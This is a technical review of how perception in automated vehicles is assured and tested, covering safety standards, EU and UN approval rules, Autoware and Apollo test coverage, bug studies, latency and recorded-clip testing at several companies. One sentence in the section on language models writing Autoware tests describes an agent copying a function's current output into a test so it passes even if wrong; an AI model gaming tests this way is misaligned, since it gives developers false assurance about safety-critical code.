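Under ISO 21448, developers first look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. They test the system under these conditions and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. They then search for unknown dangerous scenarios, for example by driving in varied traffic, and estimate how likely the ones they haven't found are. The evidence for a learned detector is therefore a list of triggering conditions, test results for each, and an estimate of what is missing from the list. The standard gives no maximum miss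 rate, so developers have to set and defend their own acceptance criteria.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It applies to the learned component, while ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary software and hardware around it. The 2025 case study *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies only these two documents to a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector also needs ISO 21448.

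According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive the requirements for a learned component from several sources, including the safety requirements of the whole system, a definition of the inputs the component will receive, and weaknesses discovered in operation. They then need evidence that the data match the defined inputs and that the trained network meets the requirements.

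ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the error rates either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. No such translation exists for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask a driver to take over.

An example with invented traffic figures shows what it involves. Suppose the limit is one death in 10 million hours of driving, a figure that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) offers as a guide. Suppose also that somebody steps in front of the car once every 100 hours, and that one in ten misses in this situation kills the person. If p is the probability of a miss, then

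1/100 × p × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000, so p = 1/10,000

The detector can miss at most one such person in 10,000, even if no other kind of accident ever causes a death. By the 3/n rule, developers would need 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to show this with 95 percent confidence. If people step out every 10 hours instead, developers would need 300,000 encounters. The detector's requirement depends heavily on traffic figures that its developers may not have.

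Two further documents apply to the whole driving system, and neither sets a minimum level of detection performance. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the system's design, verification and validation, so test results for a detector are one part of the argument that the vehicle is safe. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. For perception, it requires developers to argue that the system detects and classifies objects acceptably well and that the training and test data are suitable.

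### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Published safety cases for learned components are rare. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. SMIRK detects pedestrians with a version of YOLO. Both the software and the safety case are public.

They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages, each of which ends in an argument supported by documents:

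1. Define which part of the system the safety case covers and which system requirements affect the network.
2. Turn these into requirements for the network, taking into account where the car will drive.
3. Specify the data and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the network and check it on the internal test set.
5. Test it on verification data that had no influence on training.
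6. Install it in the complete system and test whether the car meets its safety requirements.

The evidence about SMIRK's network comes from labelled images and simulated drives, and nobody had to test the network's inner units. The simulated drives are closed-loop, so they also test whether the car brakes in time. SMIRK also flags images unlike its training data, which gives some protection in cases the tests don't cover.

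The complete case contains 34 documents or other pieces of evidence, although SMIRK is deliberately limited to a narrow set of conditions. Borg and colleagues found that simulator images without pedestrians were a particular weakness. A real street has posters, statues and coats on hangers that a detector could mistake for people, and a simple simulated street may have none of them. Choosing between trained versions was also a safety decision, because the formula that ranked them determined how many false detections the team would accept to avoid missing a pedestrian.

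The title's conclusion applies only to the simulator, and the developers themselves judged the evidence sufficient. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that AMLAS also concentrates on the period before release. SMIRK shows that developers can build a complete argument without unit tests of the network, but a real car would need far more evidence for each stage.

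### What approval authorities test

Standards are mostly voluntary, but a manufacturer in the European Union needs official approval before selling a driverless vehicle. Since 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed approval for certain uses, such as shuttles on fixed routes, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Under the regulation, manufacturers must address hazards that include missed and false detections. It also gives a non-binding guide figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation, and manufacturers can use other measures if they justify them. Demonstrating that figure by driving alone would take a fleet of 100 cars about 34 years of continuous driving without a death.

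The authority tests what the vehicle does. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car in the earlier braking example would pass even if its detector missed the person for half a second, and the test result alone would not reveal the miss.

One sentence in the regulation addresses perception separately. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate "adequate robustness" against faulty sensor data and bad conditions, but gives no number or test method. Authorities also have to simulate faults in individual units to check whether the vehicle responds safely, not to measure how well it detects objects.

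*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 for this use. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car has to stop. This is close to a detection test, but the manufacturer specifies the object, which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect.

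On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a global framework for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN regulation, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object.

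Manufacturers will have to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on safety cases, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. The rules set no detection rate for a perception module. Japan's car industry has a framework with separate perception scenarios, but it is guidance for developers rather than an approval test.

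The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government can demand a recall if it finds a defect. American officials supported the global regulation and announced in January 2026 that they would publish the draft for public comment, but publishing it does not make it binding. The federal standard closest to a perception test is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, issued with a compliance date of September 2029. It requires new cars to brake for pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness, so it too tests the whole car.

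## What studies of driving-system code show about testing perception

ISO 26262 requires unit tests for the safety-related code around a neural network. Most companies keep this code private, so researchers study open-source driving systems, mainly Autoware and Apollo, where they can run the existing tests, read the records of fixed bugs and search for new bugs.

### The tests in Autoware

The most detailed count comes from *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, the study that found no runnable tests in Autoware's perception and sensing modules. It examined a branch of the code named awsim-stable, which works with the driving simulator AWSIM. The code has more than 200,000 lines, mainly in the language C++, and each of its ten modules consists of packages. The researchers ran every test that Autoware's developers had written and recorded what the tests executed in the other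 eight modules:

| Module | Packages with tests | Functions executed, in packages with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common (shared helper code) | 14 of 44 | 296 of 451 |
| Control | 5 of 13 | 149 of 204 |
| Evaluator | 4 of 4 | 46 of 49 |
| Localization | 3 of 9 | 23 of 56 |
| Map | 2 of 4 | 5 of 29 |
| Planning | 8 of 21 | 210 of 1,313 |
| Simulator | 3 of 3 | 53 of 74 |
| Vehicle | 1 of 5 | 21 of 30 |
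| Total | 40 of 103 | 803 of 2,206 |

The tests execute 17.7 percent of the lines. The planning module accounts for much of this low coverage, because it contains 60 percent of the functions and its tests reach only 16 percent of them. Across the other seven modules, the tests reach 66 percent of functions. Developers tend to test a function thoroughly once they start, as the tests execute 89.4 percent of the lines in the branching functions they reach.

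The researchers sorted the untested code into four types:

- Whole files, including the one that estimates the car's position from a model of its movement.
- Auxiliary functions, such as one that computes the speeds along a planned trajectory.
- Statements that run only under a certain condition, such as the response when a motion sensor's message arrives too late.
- Code that catches errors, such as a failure to load a software library.

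Late messages and failed loads are rare in ordinary driving, so a recording of a normal trip seldom triggers the code that handles them. A unit test can trigger the late-message code directly by passing in a message with an old timestamp.

The researchers also had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, write the missing tests. They first gave the models only the source file containing the function to be tested, then added information about the packages the function depends on and examples of other code calling it.

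| Functions to test | Information given | Test files that compiled, GPT-4o-mini | Test files that compiled, GPT-4o | Lines executed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 that developers had tested | Source file | 22.3% | 26.7% | 11.4% |
| The same 390 | Source file, dependencies and examples | 29.5% | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| 736 that developers had not tested | Source file, dependencies and examples | 11.5% | 15.9% | 6.7% |

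Most test files did not compile, often because the model had called a function that did not exist or that the test could not access. Both models date from 2024 and are much worse at programming than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. Compilation errors are also the easiest for a current coding agent to correct, since it can read the compiler's message and try again.

Wrong expected values are harder to correct. About 70 percent of the individual tests that compiled ran without an error, and most of the others failed because the code's result differed from the expected value the model had written. The researchers attribute these mismatches to the models' poor understanding of the functions, but a mismatch can also mean that the function has a bug. If an agent copies the function's current output into the test, the test will pass even if that output is wrong, and it will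 detect only later changes to the output.

### The missing perception tests

According to the study, the perception and sensing modules lack tests because their performance depends more on neural networks and sensors than on the logic of the code. This fairly describes CenterPoint's accuracy, but not the tracker, the filters or the code that merges lidar clouds, which are ordinary programs whose outputs a developer can calculate.

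The finding also applies only to the awsim-stable branch. Autoware's main repository has unit tests in some perception and sensing packages, for example for CenterPoint's removal of duplicate boxes and for the correction of lidar points for the car's movement. Apollo's public code has also included perception tests, including tests of the algorithm that matches new detections to tracked objects. These examples show that developers can write such tests and consider them worth having, although the presence of test files does not show how much of the code they execute.

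Research code, from which many detectors originate, is in a worse state. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) examined 178 code repositories for detectors listed in the rankings of nuScenes and KITTI, another public driving dataset. Of the initial 719 ranking entries, 421 had no link to any code. Only 13 of the 178 repositories (7.3 percent) used a service that automatically builds or checks the code after each change. The paper does not report how many had unit tests, but without such a service, developers have to remember to run any tests themselves.

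The researchers also analysed the code with programs that look for errors without running it. Again, 13 repositories met their minimum standard for use in a product, which was no critical errors and no severe security problems. In 69 repositories, they found code that catches an error and then does nothing. If a lidar file fails to load, such code may continue with missing data and report no problem. These tools raise false alarms, so some of the errors they count may be harmless. The figures also do not describe the software in cars, because a company may rewrite a research detector before using it.

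### A unit test for duplicate removal

A detector often outputs several boxes for one person. Non-maximum suppression is the step that removes the duplicates. The code keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until it has dealt with all of them. A developer can test it without a network, a sensor or a labelled image:

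```python
def test_removes_duplicate_box():
    boxes = [(100, 50, 140, 150),
             (110, 50, 150, 150),
             (400, 50, 440, 150)]
    scores = [0.9, 0.8, 0.7]
    kept = remove_duplicates(boxes, scores, max_iou=0.5)
    assert kept == [0, 2]
```

Each box is given by its left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. All three are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The first two share an area of 30 × 100 = 3,000 and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. Their IoU is therefore 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the code should delete the box with the score of 0.8. The third box overlaps neither and should stay. Python counts from zero, so the expected result is boxes 0 and 2.

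This small test catches several plausible mistakes:

| Mistake in the code | Boxes kept | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the lowest score | 1 and 2 | Fails |
| Deletes boxes with an IoU below the threshold | 0 and 1 | Fails |
| Counts the shared area twice, giving an IoU of 0.375 | 0, 1 and 2 | Fails |
| Lets a deleted box delete further boxes | 0 and 2 | Passes |

To catch the last mistake, the developer can move the third box so that its left edge is at 120 and its right edge is at 160. Its IoU is then 0.6 with the second box and 0.33 with the first. The code should delete the second box because it overlaps the first too much, but keep the third, whose only large overlap is with the deleted box. The faulty code deletes the third box too, which in a crowd could remove a person whom the network had found.

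Correct code can also discard the detection of a real person. If one pedestrian stands partly in front of another, their boxes may have an IoU of 0.6, and code with a lower threshold will delete one of them, as designed. A higher threshold would keep both boxes but leave more duplicates elsewhere. A unit test can't determine the right threshold, so developers have to choose it by measuring missed and false detections on labelled images.

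### Other code with a calculable answer

Coordinate transforms convert a position measured by a sensor into a position relative to the car. Suppose a lidar sits 1.5 metres ahead of the car's reference point, faces left, and measures an object 10 metres straight in front of it. The object is then 1.5 metres ahead of the reference point and 10 metres to its left. A test with this one point would reveal a wrong sign, which would place the object on the right side of the car.

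Time synchronisation pairs data that sensors recorded at nearly the same moment. If a camera image was taken at 10.00 seconds and lidar clouds at 9.95 and 10.08 seconds, the code should pair the image with the earlier cloud. If that cloud is missing and the permitted gap is 0.06 seconds, the code should report no match. Pairing the image with the later cloud would combine data recorded 0.08 seconds apart, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.1 metres in that time.

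*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing bug in code that received traffic-light signals from the perception module and an external source. When the perception message was too old, the code should have deleted the perception signals, but it deleted the external ones. For example, if the perception module last reported a green light five seconds ago and the external source now reports red, the faulty code would discard the red light and keep the old green one. A unit test for this bug needs only those two messages, and the developers fixed it by changing one variable name.

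GPU kernels, small programs that run in many parallel copies on a graphics chip, can sort lidar points into a detector's grid. To test such a kernel, a developer can write a slow, simple version for an ordinary processor and check that both put the same points into the same cells. Points exactly on the edge of a cell are especially useful test inputs, because rounding can move them into the neighbouring cell. The tests need a suitable graphics chip, which the servers that run a project's automatic tests may lack.

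A whole module is harder to isolate than a function because it needs messages from other modules. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have worked on letting developers test each of Apollo's modules without starting the entire driving system. The test program then has to supply the missing messages. Tabani and colleagues, from the same centre, had earlier compared Apollo with the software guidelines in ISO 26262. Camara and colleagues report that Tabani's team found significant gaps, particularly in modules that use deep-learning libraries not designed for safety-critical systems.

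### Bugs in the records

Testing the code around the networks and sensors helps much only if that code also causes perception failures. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large study of bugs in Autoware and Apollo, *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*. They examined 16,851 code changes, found 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes and 18 kinds of affected component. Both systems have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly useful for its categories.

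Chen and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, extended the record to 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023. At the statement level, the most common repairs were to function calls (23.9 percent) and `if` conditions (18.3 percent). Unit tests are good at catching wrong conditions. Wrong calls often involve two components, so developers also need integration tests, which run several components together.

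Of the fixes, 22.9 percent improved path planning, 13.6 percent corrected how data passed through the program and only 2.3 percent corrected the interpretation of sensor data. The last figure leaves out some perception bugs. The fix for the outdated signals, for instance, is classed as "environmental adaptability". The study also counts only fixes that changed a single file, and developers who retrain a network because it misses cyclists may not change any code. Three quarters of the fixes come from Autoware, which has the larger planning module.

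Bug records from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, show a similar pattern. In a study summarised by Tang and colleagues, 31 percent of 235 bugs concerned the connection to particular car models and 26 percent concerned planning or control, so more than half were outside the neural network.

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, a program that searches for new bugs by repeatedly changing the traffic, weather and road surface in a simulator and checking for collisions and traffic violations. It found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program supplied with the simulator. Kim and colleagues placed nine of the 30 in sensing or perception, where they include working out the car's own position. They traced all nine to errors in the program's logic, and the developers had confirmed three of the nine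 when the study appeared.

In one of the confirmed bugs, Autoware classified the road as an obstacle at the bottom of a steep hill. The car's lidar pointed down at the flat road ahead, and the perception code did not check whether the lidar points belonged to the ground, so the car stopped permanently. In three unconfirmed bugs, Autoware detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs but did not label them, so the car did not react to them. A developer could reproduce the labelling step in a unit test with a single detected sign.

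Another bug would probably have passed such tests. Autoware's perception code measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and its planner treated the car as a point. While turning, the car hit a stationary obstacle with the edge of its bumper. Each function may well return what its developer expected, and the error appears only when both run together with a car of realistic size.

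### Different results in the car

Developers usually train a network with one software library and run it in the car with another, which is faster and needs less memory. Even with identical weights, differences between the libraries can change the output. Developers can check for this without labels by giving both versions of the network the same input and comparing the outputs, a method called differential testing.

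*Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this method on PaddleInference, the library that runs Apollo's neural networks. Its tool takes parts of the networks in Apollo and Autoware, changes some of their operations and assembles the parts into new networks. It discards any network that crashes in the training library. It runs the rest in both libraries on recorded camera images and lidar point clouds, and reports a bug if a network crashes in PaddleInference, if only one library produces an invalid number, or if any output values differ between the two by more than 0.1.

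In six hours, Scalpel generated 512 networks that could run in Apollo and found 16 crashes, ten of which developers confirmed. Four crashes came from faulty optimisation, such as discarding data that a later step still needed, four from functions missing from the car's library, and three from running out of memory. Scalpel also found 21 cases of invalid or inconsistent numbers according to the paper's abstract, or 22 according to its results. The main causes were rounding errors and operations that the two libraries implement differently. In TensorRT, the library that Autoware uses, Scalpel found nine crashes and 16 numerical bugs.

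A difference of 0.1 in a detection score can determine whether the system reports a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's score is 0.40 on the training computer and 0.30 in the car, a cut-off of 0.35 discards the detection only in the car. A test with labelled images on the training computer would count the pedestrian as detected.

The numbers do not measure how often this happens in practice. Scalpel tested altered networks rather than the ones Apollo and Autoware supply. It also counted each network that triggered a numerical difference as a separate bug, so several bugs may share one cause. Developers can get more relevant evidence by running the same comparison on their own trained network each time they convert it for the car, although this will not reveal a pedestrian whom both the original and converted networks miss.

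### Correct results that arrive too late

A detector can also find every object and still take too long. Lidars in Apollo and Autoware normally deliver ten point clouds a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. When the detector falls behind, both systems process the newest cloud next and drop the ones in between.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues measured these delays on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Autoware's lidar detection took 128 milliseconds on average in simulated traffic, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.8 metres. Autoware dropped 6.8 percent of the point clouds. Apollo took 116 milliseconds on a sample of nuScenes recordings and dropped 52.7 percent, but the lidar in those recordings delivers 20 clouds a second, twice Apollo's usual rate.

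Pham and colleagues found that busy scenes take longer to process in Apollo. Each additional detection added about 0.8 milliseconds, so 40 more objects would add about 32 milliseconds. One reason is duplicate removal, which in the worst case compares every pair of boxes. That takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. The small test with three boxes would pass no matter how slow the code became.

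The testing tool ADPerf modifies existing recordings so that detectors take longer to process them. It adds stray points beside objects, copies vehicles or moves objects closer together. Copying vehicles had the largest effect on CenterPoint, the type of detector that Autoware uses. It increased CenterPoint's average processing time by 11.5 milliseconds and raised the estimated share of dropped point clouds to 16.25 percent. For PointPillars, the type used in Apollo, adding stray points had a greater effect than copying vehicles. Developers therefore need to test their own detector with several kinds of difficult scene.

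Pham and colleagues also showed how such delays can affect a whole drive. In a simulator, Autoware took 30 seconds to travel 60 metres and change lanes. After they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the share of point clouds that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8 to 23 percent. The detector was as accurate as before, but the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so.

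They traced the failure through the software. Because of the dropped point clouds, the tracker received no detections of some vehicles for more than a second and marked them as gone. When these vehicles were detected again, the tracker treated them as new objects with no past positions. The prediction module then produced poor forecasts, and the planner kept recalculating its path until the car froze.

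This is one demonstration in one simulator, and the effects were milder on recorded data, where the estimated gaps never exceeded two point clouds in a row and the error in the predicted final positions grew by at most 0.34 metres. Still, neither a unit test of the tracker nor an accuracy test of the detector would detect this perception failure. Developers can add a time limit to a test, but the result applies only to the computer that runs it.

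### Code coverage during simulated drives

Kim and colleagues also measured how much of Autoware's code ran during six hours of testing with DriveFuzz. Code coverage quickly reached about 32 percent and stayed there. But the car kept behaving in new ways, and it had collisions and broke speed limits in scenarios that executed no additional code.

The unexecuted code included the graphical interface, visualisation tools and alternative controllers that were not in use, so the figure does not mean that the tests missed two thirds of the driving software. But the plateau shows that developers should keep testing after coverage stops rising. Kim and colleagues therefore guided their search by how badly the car drove, for example how hard it braked or whether it skidded. In a separate comparison, the guided search found an average of 19 instances of misbehaviour in six hours, compared with 10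 without the guidance.

### Private test suites

Companies that build products on Autoware or Apollo can add tests to their own copies of the code without publishing them. The 17.7 percent line coverage in the awsim-stable branch therefore reflects only the public tests for one version, and TIER IV or its customers may run others. Companies that develop their own driving software usually publish neither the code nor the tests, so outsiders cannot calculate their coverage. Camara and colleagues warn that unpublished perception code may differ in quality from the repositories they examined.

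## What engineers report testing, and how they use recorded clips

Most companies keep their tests private, so researchers have asked engineers what they do. In the engineers' answers, "unit test" has a second meaning for learned components. It often refers to a short, labeled driving recording that engineers replay through the perception software.

### Two surveys of practitioners

After ten interviews with developers, Lou and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,978 people, some of whom they found through Twitter, LinkedIn and GitHub. They received 100 complete responses, 54 percent of them from people who worked at research institutes.

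Eight of the ten interviewees and 52 percent of the survey respondents said they did unit testing, but the term covered two practices. Developers wrote ordinary unit tests for control logic. For neural networks, they cut short segments out of driving recordings, labelled them by hand and called these unit tests too. The 52 percent therefore doesn't show how many respondents test the code around a network. Three interviewees complained that there were too many possible driving situations and that preparing the recordings took a lot of time.

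Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, also analysed 100 answers. Ten came from pilot participants in their own professional networks, and they selected the other 90 from 206 replies to 5,200 emails. Of the 100 respondents, 59 worked at research institutes. Most questions went to only some of them, so the percentages refer to different groups:

| Group | Answer | Share | People |
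|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 respondents | Work on a system with separate modules | 80% | 80 |
| Those 80 | Test modules separately | 75% | 60 |
| Those 60 | Test the perception module | 70% | 42 |
| Those 60 | Use black-box tests on modules | 60% | About 36 |
| 41 who test a whole modular system | Use black-box tests on it | 90% | 37 |
| 20 who work on an end-to-end system | Use black-box tests | 65% | 13 |
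| The same 20 | Use grey-box tests | 50% | 10 |
| The same 20 | Use white-box tests | 0% | 0 |

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, a white-box test uses full access to its internals, and a grey-box test uses partial access. Respondents could choose more than one type. A black-box test of perception can use a single image, a recorded clip or a simulated scene, so the table doesn't show how common recorded clips are.

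None of the 20 people reported white-box tests, which fits the earlier point that a network's inner units have no correct values to test against. But 15 of the 20 were from research institutes, and even in a random sample, zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of up to 14 percent. Liao and colleagues suggest that the ten who reported grey-box tests may have read out values from intermediate layers to check whether they looked plausible.

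Neither sample was random, and people who answer a long questionnaire about testing probably care about it more than most. Researchers outnumbered company engineers in both surveys, so the percentages are weak evidence about the software in cars on the road. The questions also differed too much to show a trend between 2022 and 2025. There is even less information about the sensing module. In the later survey, 27 percent of respondents said they tested sensors, but the reported results cover attacks such as jamming, not code that synchronises or corrects data.

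### Replaying a recording through Autoware

TIER IV, one of the companies behind Autoware, publishes a tool called Driving Log Replayer, whose documentation shows how a recorded-clip test works. TIER IV uses it to check the sensing, localisation and perception software and to find regressions, which are faults in something that worked in an earlier version. A perception test has six steps:

1. An engineer records sensor data with a real car and cuts the recording down to the period and the data streams that the test needs.
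2. People label the objects in the recording.
3. The engineer writes a scenario file, which sets the conditions for a pass.
4. The tool starts Autoware with localisation, planning and control switched off, and plays the recording.
5. The perception module processes the data as if they came from live sensors, and the tool compares each list of objects it publishes with the labels for that moment.
6. When the recording ends, the tool shuts Autoware down and writes the results for every frame to a file.

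Localisation can stay off because the recording already contains the car's position. Using that recorded position keeps localisation errors out of the perception result. Planning and control aren't needed because the test is open-loop.

The engineer also chooses where the recorded data enters the software. The replay can start with the lidar's raw data packets, which then go through the sensing module, or with the merged point cloud stored in the recording. Starting from the merged cloud skips the code that corrects and merges lidar data, so passing the test is no evidence that this code works.

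The tool can match detections to labels by IoU or by the distance between the two centres. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists other choices that affect the result, including the labelling policy, how partly hidden objects are treated, and the area in which errors matter for safety. Two teams that make different choices can therefore reach different verdicts on the same software and the same clip.

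### What a 95 percent pass rate allows

The sample scenario in TIER IV's *Evaluate perception* has two criteria. Both use a method named `num_gt_tp`, which measures the share of labelled objects in a frame that the software detects. For objects within 50 metres, the difficulty level is "hard", which requires the software to detect at least 75 percent. For objects farther away, it is "easy", which requires at least 25 percent. Engineers can also set their own percentage.

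The clip passes a criterion if at least 95 percent of the evaluated frames meet it. A 20-second clip with ten frames a second has 200 frames, so 190 of them must succeed. (The documentation prints this inequality the wrong way round, so read literally it would fail a perfect run.)

These settings allow serious misses. The ten permitted failures can occur in a row and last a full second, long enough for the car in the earlier braking example to hit the pedestrian. The 75 percent level is even more lenient in a scene with few objects. If the near zone contains three parked cars and a person at the kerb, a detector that finds the cars but never the person scores 75 percent in every frame, and the clip passes with 200 successes out of 200.

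An engineer can prevent this by narrowing the distance range until it contains only the person. Each frame then scores either 0 or 100 percent, and requiring a higher pass rate limits how long a miss can last. The sample values are only illustrative, and TIER IV may use stricter ones internally, but readers still need to know the criterion to interpret a report that a clip "passed".

The number of successes needed to pass also depends on how many frames the tool evaluates. It skips a frame if no label lies within 75 milliseconds of it, and it calculates the pass rate only from the object lists it receives. As described earlier, Autoware drops point clouds when its detector runs late. If the detector sends only 150 lists instead of 200, the 50 missing lists don't count as failures, and 143 successes are enough.

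The tool can also report average results across many clips. The average helps engineers compare two versions of a network, but it can hide a clip in which the new version fails completely, so they also need the result for each clip.

### Empty areas and clips without labels

Scoring the software by the share of labelled objects it finds does not penalise false detections. TIER IV's *False Positive Evaluation of perception* describes a separate test for them. The engineer marks an area that should be empty, and a frame fails if the software reports a box or an obstacle point inside it. This test would suit the bug in which Autoware mistook the road at the bottom of a hill for an obstacle. It also needs much less labelling, because the engineer draws one outline instead of a box around every object.

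Kognic's *Common Sense* proposes combining the two ideas by having people mark only the objects that a system must detect, such as a pedestrian about to cross, and the areas that it must report as empty, such as the clear lane ahead. Kognic sells labelling services, so it has an interest in such tests, but its main argument is sound. A detector does not become safe at any particular average precision, whereas missing a pedestrian in plain view is a clear reason to keep the system off the road. Kognic presents the tests as a minimum, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

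Another variant, TIER IV's *Evaluate Annotationless Perception*, needs no labels. It calculates measures from the software's own output and checks that they stay within a range around set thresholds. Engineers can also take the thresholds from an earlier test result. For example, if a measure averaged 0.20 in the old version and the permitted range is 0 to 1.1 times that value, the new version passes with a value of up to 0.22. Some developers in the survey by Lou and colleagues similarly checked that a lane detector gave consistent results from one video frame to the next.

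Engineers can easily run such tests on any recording to find unexpected changes, but the tests can't show that the old version was right. If both versions fail to detect the same person, every measure may stay within its range. A measure also always passes if the engineer hasn't set a threshold for it.

### Test sets at Tesla, Aurora and Motional

Companies have described similar tests in talks and safety reports. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* summarises a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. Tesla ran new networks in customers' cars and observed their predictions without letting the networks drive. Engineers turned wrong predictions into new "unit tests", added similar examples to the training data, and retrained the network. They went through this loop seven times for one release. To find useful scenes, they had written 221 triggers, rules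 that made cars save recordings of particular situations.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses separate terms for the two meanings of "unit test". In Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020), a unit test checks code, such as a function that calculates velocity, while a perception test uses labelled recordings. For example, if a cyclist passes very close to a vehicle, specialists label the cyclist and the speed, and engineers check whether new software versions get both right. Some perception tests count how many pedestrians the software identifies across many scenes, while others check a single capability, such as detecting the cyclist right beside the vehicle.

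Five years later, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) states that most perception tests still come from real recordings, although the company is developing simulated sensor data for rare and dangerous situations. In the report's example, there is debris in the truck's lane. Specialists label what the object is and whether it is moving, and engineers replay the scene through each new version of the software.

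Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, uses the word "resimulation" in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) for replaying a logged road event with new software and applying pass/fail criteria. These tests can cover the whole driving system as well as perception. According to Motional's *Technically Speaking Scenario Mining*, recordings of an empty highway won't reveal a regression, so engineers search for moments when the car tapped the brakes or swerved, or when the safety driver took over.

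This search finds only problems that led to a reaction. If the software misses a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, nobody brakes and the log looks normal. Motional's *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* describes a second method that can find some of these cases. The company runs a more powerful perception program on the recordings afterwards and looks for places where its results differ from those of the software in the car. The offline program can use later frames, so it may find a pedestrian behind a tree whom the car's software could not detect at the time.

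Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end system. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said the network can still output objects or traffic lights on request, which helps with debugging. He called evaluation the hardest of the three main problems he discussed. A random sample of recordings is mostly uneventful highway driving, so engineers have to build a balanced test set, which he described as "extremely important but very tedious work".

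Tesla also tests new networks on old failures. In one of Elluswamy's examples, an earlier version had driven a bit too close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a car, and the newer version moved aside much sooner. Replaying the recorded video could not show this, because it contains only the view from the original path. Tesla uses another neural network to generate video that changes with the car's actions, which makes the test closed-loop.

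The three companies describe these tests without giving the number of clips, the pass marks or how often a new version fails. Their accounts are good evidence that testing with recorded clips is an established method, but not that any company's test set is adequate.

### Regressions, stale recordings and overfitting

Recorded clips work well for finding regressions. Suppose a new network fails on 8 of 500 clips that the old one passed. An engineer can watch those eight clips and may notice that they all show cyclists at night, a pattern that a small drop in average precision would not reveal. The recordings also contain real sensor noise, dirt and glare.

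A recorded clip can test only for a problem that somebody has already thought of or encountered. One developer told Lou and colleagues that his team had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset on California highways, which they had not expected when they planned their scenario tests. Once they knew of the problem, they could use a sunset clip to check later versions for the same failure.

Clips also give little information about how much an error matters for driving. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang point out that researchers have studied how perception errors affect driving quality far less than they have studied "unit test metrics" for the perception module alone. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle can lower a clip's score as much as missing a pedestrian in front of it. Li and Yang therefore propose judging a perception error by its effect on the planner. Open-loop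 results can also be misleading for end-to-end systems. Elluswamy warned that a network trained on large amounts of human driving may do very well on recordings and still drive badly.

The recordings become less useful when the sensors change. If a company mounts its lidar half a metre higher on a new truck, the laser beams hit different parts of every object, and some previously hidden objects become visible. Relabelling the old recording can't fix this, because it doesn't contain the points the lidar would measure from its new position. Small differences between cars matter too, so TIER IV's tool lets engineers specify the vehicle for each recording and use the right calibration. Removing a sensor causes fewer problems. When Tesla gave up radar in 2021, the camera images in its old recordings were still valid inputs.

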